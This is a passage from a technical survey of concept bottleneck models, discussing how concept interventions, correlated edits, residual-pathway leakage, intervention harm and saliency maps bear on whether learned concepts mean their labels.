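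For a single edit, this reduces to the shift described earlier, covariance ÷ variance × change in the edited logit. Suppose "black wings" and "black tail" each have a mean logit of −1, or a probability of 27%, which rounds to 0. Suppose also that the variance of the wings logit and its covariance with the tail logit are both 2. Setting the wings logit to 3 changes it by 4, which raises the tail logit by 2 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4, to 3, or a probability of 95%. In the model with the score 2a + 2b − 2, correcting the wings now gives a score of 2 + 1.9 − 2 = 1.9, so the probability of a crow is 0.87 instead of 0.50.

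The inverse matrix Σₛₛ⁻¹ prevents double counting when a user makes several related edits. Say the logits for black wings, black back and black tail each have a variance of 1, and each pair has a covariance of 0.8. Raising the wing logit by 4 raises the tail logit by 3.2. Raising the back logit by 4 as well brings the tail's total increase to only 3.56, because black wings had already made a black back likely.

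Hoffmann and colleagues measured an area under the intervention curve on CUB of 0.955 for an ordinary model and 0.967 for a stochastic one. Adding a covariance matrix to a trained model while keeping the rest fixed gave 0.968. Training this addition took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for training a stochastic model from scratch.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead trains a network to give low scores, or energies, to combinations of inputs, concepts and answers that fit together. After a correction, the model searches for values of the other concepts that fit both the image and the corrected value. Because the energy also depends on how well the concepts fit the answer, correcting a wing concept can make "crow" more likely, which can in turn make "black tail" more likely. The predicted species may then help determine the concepts that are supposed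 to explain it.

The latest extension, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), adds unnamed variables that can hold whatever the concept list leaves out, and includes them in the joint normal distribution. An edit to "black wings" can then shift both "black tail" and several unlabeled variables. With 22 of CUB's usual 112 concepts, the residual model reached 68.2% accuracy before any edits, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic model without the extra variables. The residual model's accuracy rose above 90% after a full intervention.

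Edits may have little effect even when they are carried over to the unnamed variables. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 unnamed variables and did not train the model on simulated edits, correcting the concepts hardly changed its accuracy. Training the model to predict well after a full intervention restored the effect of corrections. The method also depends on how much the named and unnamed variables vary together for a given image. If they are related only across images, the covariance matrix may carry over very little of an edit.

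### Testing a concept alone or with its companions

These methods help a user who wants the right answer, because each correction also updates correlated concepts. For the same reason, they make an edit a weaker test of any single concept. In the table of four predictors, correcting the wings and setting the tail to 0.95 gives a crow probability between 0.86 and 0.89 every time, even for the predictor that ignores the wings. A tester who saw that predictor's probability jump from 0.12 to 0.86 might credit the "black wings" value, although the whole effect came from the tail. Even with the score 2a + 2b − 2, the rise from 0.50 to 0.87 comes from a tail value that nobody checked. If the edit also changes unnamed variables, as in the residual models, the tester may be unable to describe what else changed.

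The main reply is that real concepts depend on each other, so editing one alone may be unnatural. Singhi and colleagues argue that confirming one concept gives information about others that tend to occur with it. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If a user enters yellow as its main colour, its crown is probably yellow too. On this view, a predictor trained on real birds should be tested on plausible birds, and a strange response to an implausible one is not evidence against the concept labels.

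This reply is convincing when the concepts depend on each other by definition. A bird cannot be both small and medium-sized, so the tester should change both concepts together, as in a group edit, which adds no guesswork.

The case for carrying an edit over to correlated concepts is much weaker when the concepts only tend to occur together. A great black-backed gull has black wings and a white tail. Even if the training data contains no such gulls, an isolated edit to "black wings" gives the predictor the same values that an accurate encoder would give for one. The predictor with the score 4a − 2 would then give the gull a 0.88 probability of being a crow, while the one with 4b − 2 would give it 0.12. A carried-over edit hides this difference, which could matter a great deal once the model is in use.

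Carrying the edit over can also spoil a correct prediction. Suppose the encoder misses this gull's black wings but correctly reads its tail as white. With the score 2a + 2b − 2, correcting the wings alone gives a crow probability of 0.50. If the edit also sets "black tail" to 0.95, that probability rises to 0.87. Something like this may happen in practice. On AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections slightly worsened the model's concept predictions overall, before later ones improved them.

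*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions that represent concepts inside a trained network until they are at right angles to each other. This makes it easier to insert or remove one concept without also changing the concepts that usually occur with it. But it does not show how a task predictor should respond to a combination of concepts that was absent from its training data.

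A tester can make both kinds of edit on the same model. The covariance matrix that Hoffmann and colleagues add is convenient for this because switching it off restores the original model's predictions exactly. The tester can enter "black wings" with the matrix off, then with it on, and record which other concepts changed the second time.

Counting how often the resulting combination occurs in the training annotations helps the tester interpret the isolated edit, and takes little effort for pairs of concepts. If black wings and white tails often occur together, the predictor's response is reasonable evidence of how it uses "black wings". If they never do, the response still indicates how the model would classify such a bird, but it may reflect an arbitrary division of weight between the wings and the tail. More edits to the same model cannot show whether it does. The tester would need annotated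 birds with only one of the two correlated features, and a task predictor trained on them.

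## When the concept list is incomplete

A concept set is incomplete when the input X contains information about the task answer Y that the true concept values C lack, or I(Y; X | C) > 0. For example, crows and ravens both have black wings and no white belly, so a task predictor that receives only those two concepts cannot tell the birds apart, even when both values are correct. Designers often compensate by giving the task predictor a second source of information. Editing the concepts then changes only part of what the predictor receives, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

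### Why lists fall short, and what fills the gap

Espinosa Zarlenga expects most real concept lists to be incomplete, because annotating many concepts for every training example is expensive and people rarely know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Language models can suggest concepts and image models can annotate them, but bottleneck models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept lists are probably incomplete too. This method also requires concepts that someone can put into words and a general-purpose model can recognize, which may rule out some specialized fields.

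The problem doesn't appear in CUB with the usual 112 concepts, because the majority vote gives each species its own list of values. Researchers delete concepts to study incomplete lists. A common version of CUB keeps seven of the 28 concept groups, including bill shape, breast colour and tail pattern, which leaves 22 concepts. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, a linear predictor that received the true values of 22 concepts identified the species 84.9% of the time. With nine of the 85 concepts in AwA2, accuracy was 76.2%. A model whose linear predictor receives only these concepts is unlikely to exceed these accuracies, even if its encoder never makes a mistake.

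A residual pathway carries information outside the named concepts to the task predictor. The hybrid model of Mahinpei and colleagues adds unlabeled units to the concept layer, so the answer becomes f(ĉ, z), where z holds the values of those units. Other designs train a second predictor on the network's internal representation and add its output to the concept-based score. Concept embedding models need no separate pathway, because each concept's vector comes from the image and can carry information that the concept list leaves out.

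In all these designs, editing a concept leaves the extra information intact. If a residual unit responds to the size of the bird, its value doesn't change when a user corrects "black wings", so the predictor can still distinguish a raven from a crow. If the extra information is instead encoded in the concept's single number, the edit erases it.

Adding a residual pathway makes the models more accurate, but their answers no longer depend on the concepts alone. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model relies on this pathway by running it twice. In the second run, they replace each image's residual values with values from the training set and average the resulting predictions. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs that get the same answer both times. With 1,000 test images,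 the inequality they use puts the true score within about 4 percentage points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. Their worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residual pathways. Penalizing the difference between the two runs during training made the models respond better to concept edits.

The score complements an intervention curve because a rising curve shows that the predictor uses the concepts, but not whether it relies on the residual pathway just as much.

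Debot and Marra also point out that a model may need its residual pathway even when the concept list is complete. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of a bird's wings and tail is black. The two concepts determine the answer, but a linear predictor can't compute it from them alone. It needs another input, such as a residual unit that is 1 when both are black. The predictor can then compute the score wings + tail − 2 × unit and answer "yes" above 0.5. Suppose both are black, but the encoder misses the black wings and the residual unit makes the same mistake, so it is 0. The score is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the model wrongly answers "yes". Correcting the wings concept raises the score to 2, but the answer is still "yes" because the residual unit is still wrong.

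Models with richer concept representations can also respond weakly to edits. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, on CUB, a concept embedding model gained less from correct concept values than an ordinary bottleneck model. The paper treats this as a measure of responsiveness, not leakage. It also tests deliberately wrong values. This is a useful addition to the usual curve because a model that bypasses its concepts should lose little from wrong values as well as gain little from correct ones.

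### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete list needs some leakage to be accurate, and that researchers should control the leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument divides each concept's representation into a part that an edit overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder that the edit leaves alone, Rᵢ. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the remainders hold all the information about the answer that the photograph contains and the true concepts lack.
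- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. The editable part of a concept adds about as much to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In a hypothetical set of bird photographs, half show gulls, a quarter show crows and a quarter show ravens. The only concept, "black wings", is true of the crows and ravens and supplies 1 bit of information about the species. Telling crows from ravens takes another bit in half of the photographs, or 0.5 bits on average. A residual unit for "large" could supply this if every raven is large and every crow is small. If half of the gulls are large too, the unit carries no information about wing colour, so "black wings" still adds its full bit and both conditions hold.

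A residual unit that detects ravens directly would also supply the missing 0.5 bits. But its activation already implies that the bird has black wings, so the concept adds only 0.69 bits on average. This unit meets the first condition but not the second.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures task error after a full intervention:

L_int = average of L(f(c, z), y) over the training examples.

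This resembles independent training, except that the predictor also receives the residual values. For cross-entropy loss and a sufficiently flexible predictor, the lowest possible loss is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so this minimum falls only when I(Y; R | C) rises, as sufficiency requires.

The derivation does not guarantee localisation. If the residual units encoded the species directly, the predictor could reduce this loss to zero without using any concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks should still come to rely on the concepts, because they tend to find simple solutions first. During training on corrected concepts, the predictor already has the true values, and using them is simpler than learning to encode the same information elsewhere. A network that began to respond to edits without any concept training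 provides some indirect support.

The main experiments use CUB with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 free units did not improve when a program corrected its concepts, and neither did several other leaky designs. With all 112 concepts, correction improved these designs, though less than it improved a leak-free model. Training with the new loss made corrections helpful with 22 concepts too.

Before any edits, the retrained hybrid model identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained leak-free model. They predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's linear predictor gives to each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two leak-free models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, whereas a hybrid model trained without the new loss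 shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

This is good evidence that the new loss makes the predictor use the concepts more as a leak-free model would, but weaker evidence that the concepts determine the answer. The comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 small weights can together affect the output more than five large ones, especially since the free units have no fixed range.

The gap between 73.3% and 47.6% also overstates how much the missing concepts matter. Marcou and colleagues got 84.9% accuracy from the true values of 22 concepts, so an incomplete list of about this quality accounts for roughly 15 points of error. Most of the leak-free model's remaining errors presumably come from concepts that its encoder predicts wrongly. The free units therefore probably compensate for the encoder's mistakes as well as for gaps in the list. Sufficiency concerns only what the true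 concepts leave out, so it does not cover compensation for the encoder's mistakes.

### How a correction can backfire

A residual unit that compensates for the encoder's mistakes can turn a correct edit into an error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of crows and half of gulls, and only the crows have black wings. The encoder misreads the wings in 100 photographs, 50 of each species, all taken in harsh light. A residual unit detects the harsh light, and the task predictor has learned to reverse the "black wings" value whenever that unit is active.

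| Photographs | "Black wings" value | Flag | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that the encoder reads correctly | Right | Off | Right |
| 100 misread, before correction | Wrong | On | Right |
| The same 100, after correction | Right | On | Wrong |

The model makes no errors until a birder corrects the concept. The flag stays on, so the predictor reverses values that are now correct, and errors rise from 0 to 100.

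Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold exactly in this example. The true concept determines the species, so the residual unit adds 0 bits and sufficiency holds. The flag alone gives no information about the species, because half of the flagged birds are crows. The predicted concept therefore adds a full bit once the flag is known, just as the true concept would on its own. The problem is how the predictor combines the two values, which neither condition restricts.

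Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the rise in expected task loss when a user sets some concepts to their true values and leaves the residual values fixed. They prove that, with an incomplete concept list, this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding, as long as the encoder makes some mistakes, however rare.

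The proof uses an answer equal to C + bU, where C is a yes-or-no concept, U is a yes-or-no factor missing from the list, and b is the weight of U. The residual unit records whether U differs from the *predicted* concept, and the task predictor recovers U by comparing the two. If the encoder misreads C, the answer is off by 1. If a user then corrects C, the predictor compares the residual unit with the corrected value and recovers the wrong U, so the answer is off by b. With mistakes on 1% of inputs and b = 10, correcting them raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. The residual unit still holds 0.92 of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires.

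The share of wrong answers stays at 1% throughout because the correction makes existing errors larger without adding new ones, so a curve of exact-answer accuracy would not show this kind of harm. The theorem also contradicts the original argument less than it might seem, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations can by itself make a model respond well to edits, which also depends on the task predictor.

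The more practical disagreement is about training on full corrections. This would penalize the predictor in the flag example, which gives 100 wrong answers once the concept is correct. But 50 concepts have 2⁵⁰ combinations of corrected and uncorrected values, and the loss is computed only for the one where every concept is correct. A user who fixes only three concepts will almost never reach that combination.

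Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish full harm, after every concept is correct, from partial harm along the way. To reduce partial harm, they add a penalty for individual steps:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

During training, a program samples random steps of this kind. The penalty changes the residual units and the task predictor but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts.

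In synthetic data with five concepts, the researchers could check all 120 orders in which the concepts can be corrected. Without either of the two extra loss terms, 84% of the orders raised the loss above its starting value at some point. Training on full corrections removed the harm from correcting every concept but left some harm from correcting only part of the list. Adding the step penalty cut that remaining harm by up to 99.7%.

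The CUB experiments used 80 lists of 50 concepts, drawn from the full set of 312 attributes, and hybrid models with 32 residual units. In these models, adding the step penalty to full-correction training cut the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy before any edits was about 78% with or without the extra losses. Less complete lists were associated with more harm, although harm also occurred with the more complete ones.

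The 91.2% figure is based on a very low threshold for harm. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. With full-correction training alone, the largest rise averaged 0.0054, equivalent to a fall in the right answer's probability from 50% to 49.7%. The step penalty reduced the rise to 0.0004. These are averages over the test set, so the loss may have risen much more for individual photographs.

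The possible gains were just as small. After full-correction training, setting all 50 concepts to their true values lowered the loss by only 0.0019 on average, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 50.1%. The concepts apparently had little influence on the answer in either direction. Interventions on a predictor that ignored the concepts would do no harm in any order and incur no step penalty, so low intervention harm is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

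Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model gained much more from corrections on the shorter list, probably in part because that experiment used the majority values for each species, whereas Verghese and colleagues used the noisier annotations for each photograph. They estimated that the true values of 50 such concepts left 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species. A list of 22 concepts with majority values can therefore be more complete than a list of 50 annotated for each photograph.

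### When the input changes and the residual goes wrong

The flag example involves familiar photographs, but a different problem arises when the input is unlike the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied inputs that the network struggles with but whose concepts a person can still read, such as noisy x-rays. Correcting the concepts should be especially valuable for these inputs. But in models with residual pathways, the noise also distorts the residual information, and that distortion remains after a user corrects every concept. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

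They added random black and white specks to the test photographs, changing up to 10% of the pixel values, and corrected randomly chosen concept groups. The table shows task accuracy on CUB with 22 concepts.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, joint training | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
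| Hybrid | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| Concept embedding, trained on simulated edits | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

After a full intervention, an ordinary bottleneck model no longer depends on the photograph, so it is equally accurate on clean and noisy images. The concept embedding model receives the same corrections for both kinds of image, but its accuracy differs by 47 points between them. That whole difference comes from information other than the concept values the program entered. A test on clean photographs alone would miss this problem, because the model's accuracy rises with intervention from 74.4% to 92.1%.

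A complete concept list does not prevent poisoning either. On AwA2 with all 85 concepts, the concept embedding model reached 98.9% on clean images after a full intervention, but only 44.8% on noisy ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose judging such results by *bounded intervenability*. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those concept values. They estimate that this classifier would be 87.6% accurate when given all 22 concepts. On noisy photographs, the hybrid model's accuracy is 63 percentage points lower, so a user would get much better results by ignoring the photograph and classifying the bird from the corrected concepts alone.

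MixCEM, their alternative, reduces the influence of the residual when the encoder is uncertain. It learns two fixed vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds an adjustment computed from the image. For "present", the resulting vector is

fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂)) × adjustment,

where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the adjustment. At 0.2, the value for the sunlit crow's black wings, it keeps 28%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The training loss also requires the model to predict the answer from the fixed vectors alone, given the true concept values, and training drops some of the adjustments at random. The predictor therefore learns to work without the residual information.

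After a full intervention, MixCEM reached 90.4% on noisy photographs, above the 87.6% standard, so some of its residual information was still useful. But it did not always recover completely. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it reached 83.7% on noisy images, compared with 98.5% on clean ones. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, where a model had supplied the concept annotations, it fell short of the standard for bounded intervenability by about 15 points with 20% of the concepts corrected and by 2.5 points with all of them corrected.

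The method also depends on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this was true for noisy photographs, but a change that left the encoder confidently wrong would let most of the adjustment through. They also acknowledge that if an image is too degraded for even a person to read a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and some of the poisoned information may remain.

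Sufficiency and localisation do not prevent this problem, because they may hold only on the data distribution where the researcher measured them. A residual unit for "large" can meet both conditions on clean photographs but respond to specks in noisy ones.

### What each side concedes about meaning

The effect of extra information on a label depends on where that information is. In a hybrid model, the "black wings" unit could mean exactly what its label says while 500 other units mostly determine the answer. The label would be right, but the list of concepts would be a poor explanation of the answer. In a concept embedding model, the extra information is inside the vector labeled "black wings", so by design that vector represents more than its label says. The intervention curves for the two models can look the same.

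Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaky model's concepts only partly explain its answers, but replies that an incomplete list gives only partial explanations whether or not the model leaks. This is true of explaining why a bird is a raven, which a short list cannot do, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer. A leak-free model's concept values fully determine its answer, so a user can trace how it reached even a wrong one. A user of the hybrid model cannot do this without interpreting the free units.

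Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make it easier for models to rely on spurious cues, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and sets it aside. The paper's comparisons of concept accuracy and weights show that a leaky model can match a leak-free one on the usual measures, which the paper itself describes as proxies for interpretability. This result would support the labels only if those measures were good tests of meaning.

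Debot and Marra are more wary of residual pathways, but they still treat named concepts as interpretable because the model learned them from annotations, and they assume the designer has already dealt with leakage inside the concepts. A perfect independence score would therefore mean that the model's answers never depend on the residual pathway, but it would not show that the "black wings" unit responds to wings.

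Verghese and colleagues keep the residual pathway and try to make it safer to use. They attribute some of the harm from interventions to unfamiliar combinations of values. So if correcting "black wings" makes an answer worse, the label may still be right, because the predictor may never have been trained on that wing value together with those residual values.

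## What a successful intervention shows and what it leaves open

A concept intervention is worth running because a model that classifies well can still fail it. Suppose an encoder for crows and gulls swaps two concepts, so the value labeled "black wings" tracks white bellies and the value labeled "white belly" tracks black wings. A task predictor trained on these values adapts to the swap, with a weight of −3 on the first value and 4 on the second, so the swap does not reduce the model's accuracy. But when a birder enters the true values for a crow, 1 for black wings and 0 for a white belly, the score is −3 and the model answers "gull". A model that ignored its concepts would also fail, because its answers would not change.

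Interventions can also reveal differences between models that concept and task accuracy miss. Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models on images of simple 3D scenes, one trained with a concept weight of λ = 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both had concept and task accuracies of essentially 100%. After a full intervention, the first model's task accuracy was still 100%, but the second's fell to about 33%.

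One researcher went further and used accuracy after a full intervention as the measure of how closely a model's concepts match their labels. The experiments used CUB with the original annotations for each photograph instead of the majority votes, which makes the task much harder. The approximate accuracies were:

| Training | No corrections | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
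| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | Near 0% | 40% to 50% |

The joint models scored worst on this measure, which makes sense if much of their accuracy came from leakage. The independent models scored best, although they identified almost none of the birds without help. But sequential and independent training produce the encoder in the same way, from the annotations alone, so the encoders should recognize black wings about equally well. The difference in their scores must come mainly from the task predictor. The researcher considered the measure a reasonable proxy but wanted a better one.

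### Replacing every concept removes the encoder

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the expected fall in task loss when edited values replace the predicted ones. For a full intervention, this is

E[L(f(g(x)), y)] − E[L(f(c), y)].

The encoder g appears only in the first term, which is the model's ordinary loss before any edits. Without a residual pathway, replacing every concept with its annotation leaves f(c), so the accuracy at the end of the curve is the task predictor's accuracy on the annotations. If the encoder gets worse while the task predictor stays the same, the first term rises and the second does not change, so the model becomes more intervenable.

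In the extreme case, the encoder is a random number generator. A task predictor trained independently on CUB's majority votes would then predict the right species about 0.5% of the time before any edits. After a full intervention, accuracy can reach 100%, a gain of 99.5 points, because each species has its own list of values. Koh and colleagues' independently trained model had a real encoder and started at 76%, so it could gain at most 24 points, and a model with a perfect encoder would gain nothing.

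The noise model's low accuracy before any edits shows that it is a poor model, but we can measure that accuracy without an intervention. Correcting every concept adds only f(c), the predictor's output on the correct concepts, which would be the same for any encoder attached to this predictor.

Partial interventions leave some of the encoder's values in place, so the middle of the curve might reveal more about recognition. In one example task, the answer is "yes" if a bird has at least two of three features, and each feature occurs in half of the birds, independently of the others. The task predictor applies this rule exactly. The table compares three encoders that output hard values. The first gets each feature right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the second guesses each one. The third detects the answer directly, perhaps from the background, and outputs it under all three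 labels. A program corrects the concepts in random order.

| Encoder | Concept accuracy | No corrections | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 90% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Random | 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Three copies of the answer | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random encoder has the largest gain and the copying encoder has the highest curve, so neither gain nor height ranks the encoders by how well they recognize the features. Concept accuracy ranks them correctly here, but it would also be high for an encoder that relied on the wrong cue in a dataset where that cue was nearly always reliable.

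A successful intervention can still provide indirect evidence about the encoder if the task predictor was trained on the encoder's outputs, as in sequential and joint training. If such a predictor works well with true values, the encoder's values must have resembled them in some useful way, at least in sign and rough scale. The model with swapped concepts failed because its predictor had learned from the encoder's outputs. An independently trained predictor is not trained on the encoder's values, so its success provides no such evidence, even though independent training often produces the best intervention curves.

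The effect of an intervention can also depend on the encoder because of how the model represents concepts. Training fits ProbCBM's two fixed vectors for a concept to the encoder's own detector for that concept, so the vectors end up nearly identical if the encoder cannot recognize it. In a test by Skirzyński and colleagues, ProbCBM assigned every robot to the same class and interventions rarely changed the answer, so in this case the failed interventions did indicate a recognition problem.

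### Which parts of the image the encoder uses

The curve provides little information about the encoder, so a tester has to examine the encoder itself. One method is a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for joint and independent models trained on CUB. They used plain gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and two refinements. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

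None of the three methods highlighted the bird's leg for "leg color" in either kind of model, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. Wrong predictions cannot explain the result, because the photographs came from the training set and both models had predicted the concepts correctly. Even in the independent model, which Margeloiu and colleagues otherwise favoured, a correct "leg color" value apparently did not depend on the leg.

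*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed the pattern with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. In an independent model with 96.85% concept accuracy, the relevance was spread over most of the bird. The eyes were often among the most relevant areas, even for concepts unrelated to eyes.

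The study also measured the distance from the most relevant pixel to the annotated position of the body part. This distance averaged around 100 pixels with relevance propagation, in images 299 pixels wide, and was about a third greater for most parts with Integrated Gradients. Neither method put the most relevant pixel close to the right part.

The same group then argued that the data was to blame, because CUB's majority votes do not always match the photograph. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) used generated images that each showed three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, such as "Four of Clubs", and the task was to name the poker hand. Every annotated card was visible, and the cards appeared in many combinations.

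For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card. A network trained without concept annotations put only 30% to 40% there, about what chance would give with three cards. Concept bottleneck models can therefore learn to use the correct part of the image without any change to the architecture or the training method.

Another version of the dataset had only 11 cards, and every image of a given hand type showed the same three. The Two and Four of Hearts, for example, always appeared together in the training data, so the encoder could identify both from either one. The encoder's concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the relevance did not fall mainly on the right card. The "Four of Clubs" and "Four of Spades" were exceptions.

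An intervention curve would not show the difference between the two versions, because a good task predictor given the true cards predicts the right hand whichever pixels the encoder uses. The result therefore supports concept bottleneck models as a class but does not show that any particular model's concepts mean their labels. It does suggest checking whether a model's training data contained enough varied combinations to separate the concepts.

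The evidence from real images is weaker. On the chest x-rays of CheXpert, Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. On average, even the best concepts had just under 40% of their positive relevance inside the outlined region. Compared with models trained on shared lists, models trained on separate annotations for each x-ray did better on some concepts, such as consolidation, and worse on others, such as lung opacity. With shared lists, the maps for different concepts highlighted nearly the same areas, so a map can score well on one concept by accident while being wrong for the rest.

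Saliency maps can themselves mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing them in two ways, by randomizing a model's parameters and by training a model on randomized labels. A map that stays much the same after either change cannot explain what the model learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps, passed these tests. Guided Grad-CAM, the method used for the x-ray maps, failed, so those maps are poor evidence for or against the concepts meaning their labels.

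The CUB result is better supported because it also appears with plain gradients. But passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the model, and such a map can still mark the wrong pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models. Still, we would expect maps that cover the whole bird if the encoder first identifies the species and then outputs that species' usual leg color. CUB's majority votes reward this strategy. A more direct test would be to cover the leg in the photograph and check whether the leg-color value changes.

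### Training a model to respond to edits

Researchers can also make a model respond well to interventions without changing what it recognizes. Laguna and colleagues did this with ordinary networks that had no concept layer. They first trained a probe q, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from the activations z of an intermediate layer. To enter the concept values c′, a program searches for new activations z′ that minimise

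λ L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L_c is the concept loss and d is a measure of distance. The program changes the activations as little as it can while making the probe's prediction match the entered values. The layers above then compute a new answer from z′.

These edits helped some networks without further training. To make them more effective, Laguna and colleagues froze the lower layers and fine-tuned the upper ones to give the right answer after an edit. The table compares how well each model's activations predicted the concepts with how the model responded to corrections.

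| Model | Concept AUC, synthetic data | Response to corrections | Concept AUC, chest x-rays | Response to corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.716 | Weaker than the bottleneck model | 0.743 | No improvement |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.716 | Similar to the bottleneck model | 0.744 | Better than the bottleneck model |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.837 | Reference | 0.744 | Reference |

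Fine-tuning greatly improved the response to corrections but could not change concept prediction, because the lower layers were frozen. On the synthetic data, a network that was clearly worse than the bottleneck model at predicting the concepts responded to corrections about as well. The x-ray task was to predict whether there was any finding, and the concepts were the 13 other attributes taken from the same radiology reports. The true concept values therefore nearly determine the answer, so the upper layers may have needed to learn only a simple rule.

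Laguna and colleagues wanted to make corrections useful to doctors, and nothing here counts against that aim. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly describes interventions as a way to give a model high-level hints. A radiologist's report of bone spurs can improve a diagnosis even if the network cannot detect bone spurs.

Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment raises a harder question because the encoder changed too. No loss compared the network's units with concept annotations. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in the next-to-last layer, assigned one concept to each, and overwrote all of them with the concepts' true values during part of the training. The loss then measured whether the network gave the right species after the overwriting. Several hundred other units could still carry any information.

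The trained network responded well to interventions on CUB. Without intervention, its 22 units predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%, compared with about 94% for models trained directly on the concepts.

On a sceptical reading, the intervention curve is no evidence that the 22 units meant anything. The loss rewarded good answers after a full correction, so the network would have given good answers after corrections even if the units had output noise when unedited.

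The AUC is separate evidence, and it suggests that the training did more than prepare the network for edits. Teaching the task predictor how to use a concept can also push the encoder towards recognizing it, because the same predictor handles both edited and unedited values. Suppose that training on corrected concepts gives the "black wings" unit a weight of 4 towards "crow". When the network next processes a photograph of a crow with no concepts edited, a higher value in that unit improves its prediction, so the ordinary task loss pushes the encoder to raise it. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that networks tend towards simple solutions also supports this explanation.

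But the push depends on the species, so it is just as strong for a crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch. Because the annotations are majority votes for each species, a unit that responded to exactly the species with black wings, by whatever cue, would have an AUC of 100%. The 80.8% shows that the units came to correlate with their concepts, but it doesn't show whether a unit detects "has black wings" or "looks like one of the species that have black wings". It would also help to know how well the same units predict the concepts when the network trains without corrections.

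Bortolotti and colleagues give a reason to doubt that correct use generally leads to correct recognition, since encoders can learn poor concepts even when the designer fixes the right rule in advance. In their example, the encoder outputs only 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and a fixed rule checks whether the sum is odd. Replacing the encoder's 1 for a seven with the true value of 7 doesn't change whether the sum is odd. The model therefore gives the right answer before, during and after a full intervention, although its encoder never recognizes individual digits.

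A similar problem arises with interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The test requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in networks with random weights when the map could be non-linear. Those networks had learned nothing, so the success must have come from fitting the map. Similarly, a concept intervention can succeed because the task predictor was fitted to true concept values.

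### What success supports for each claim

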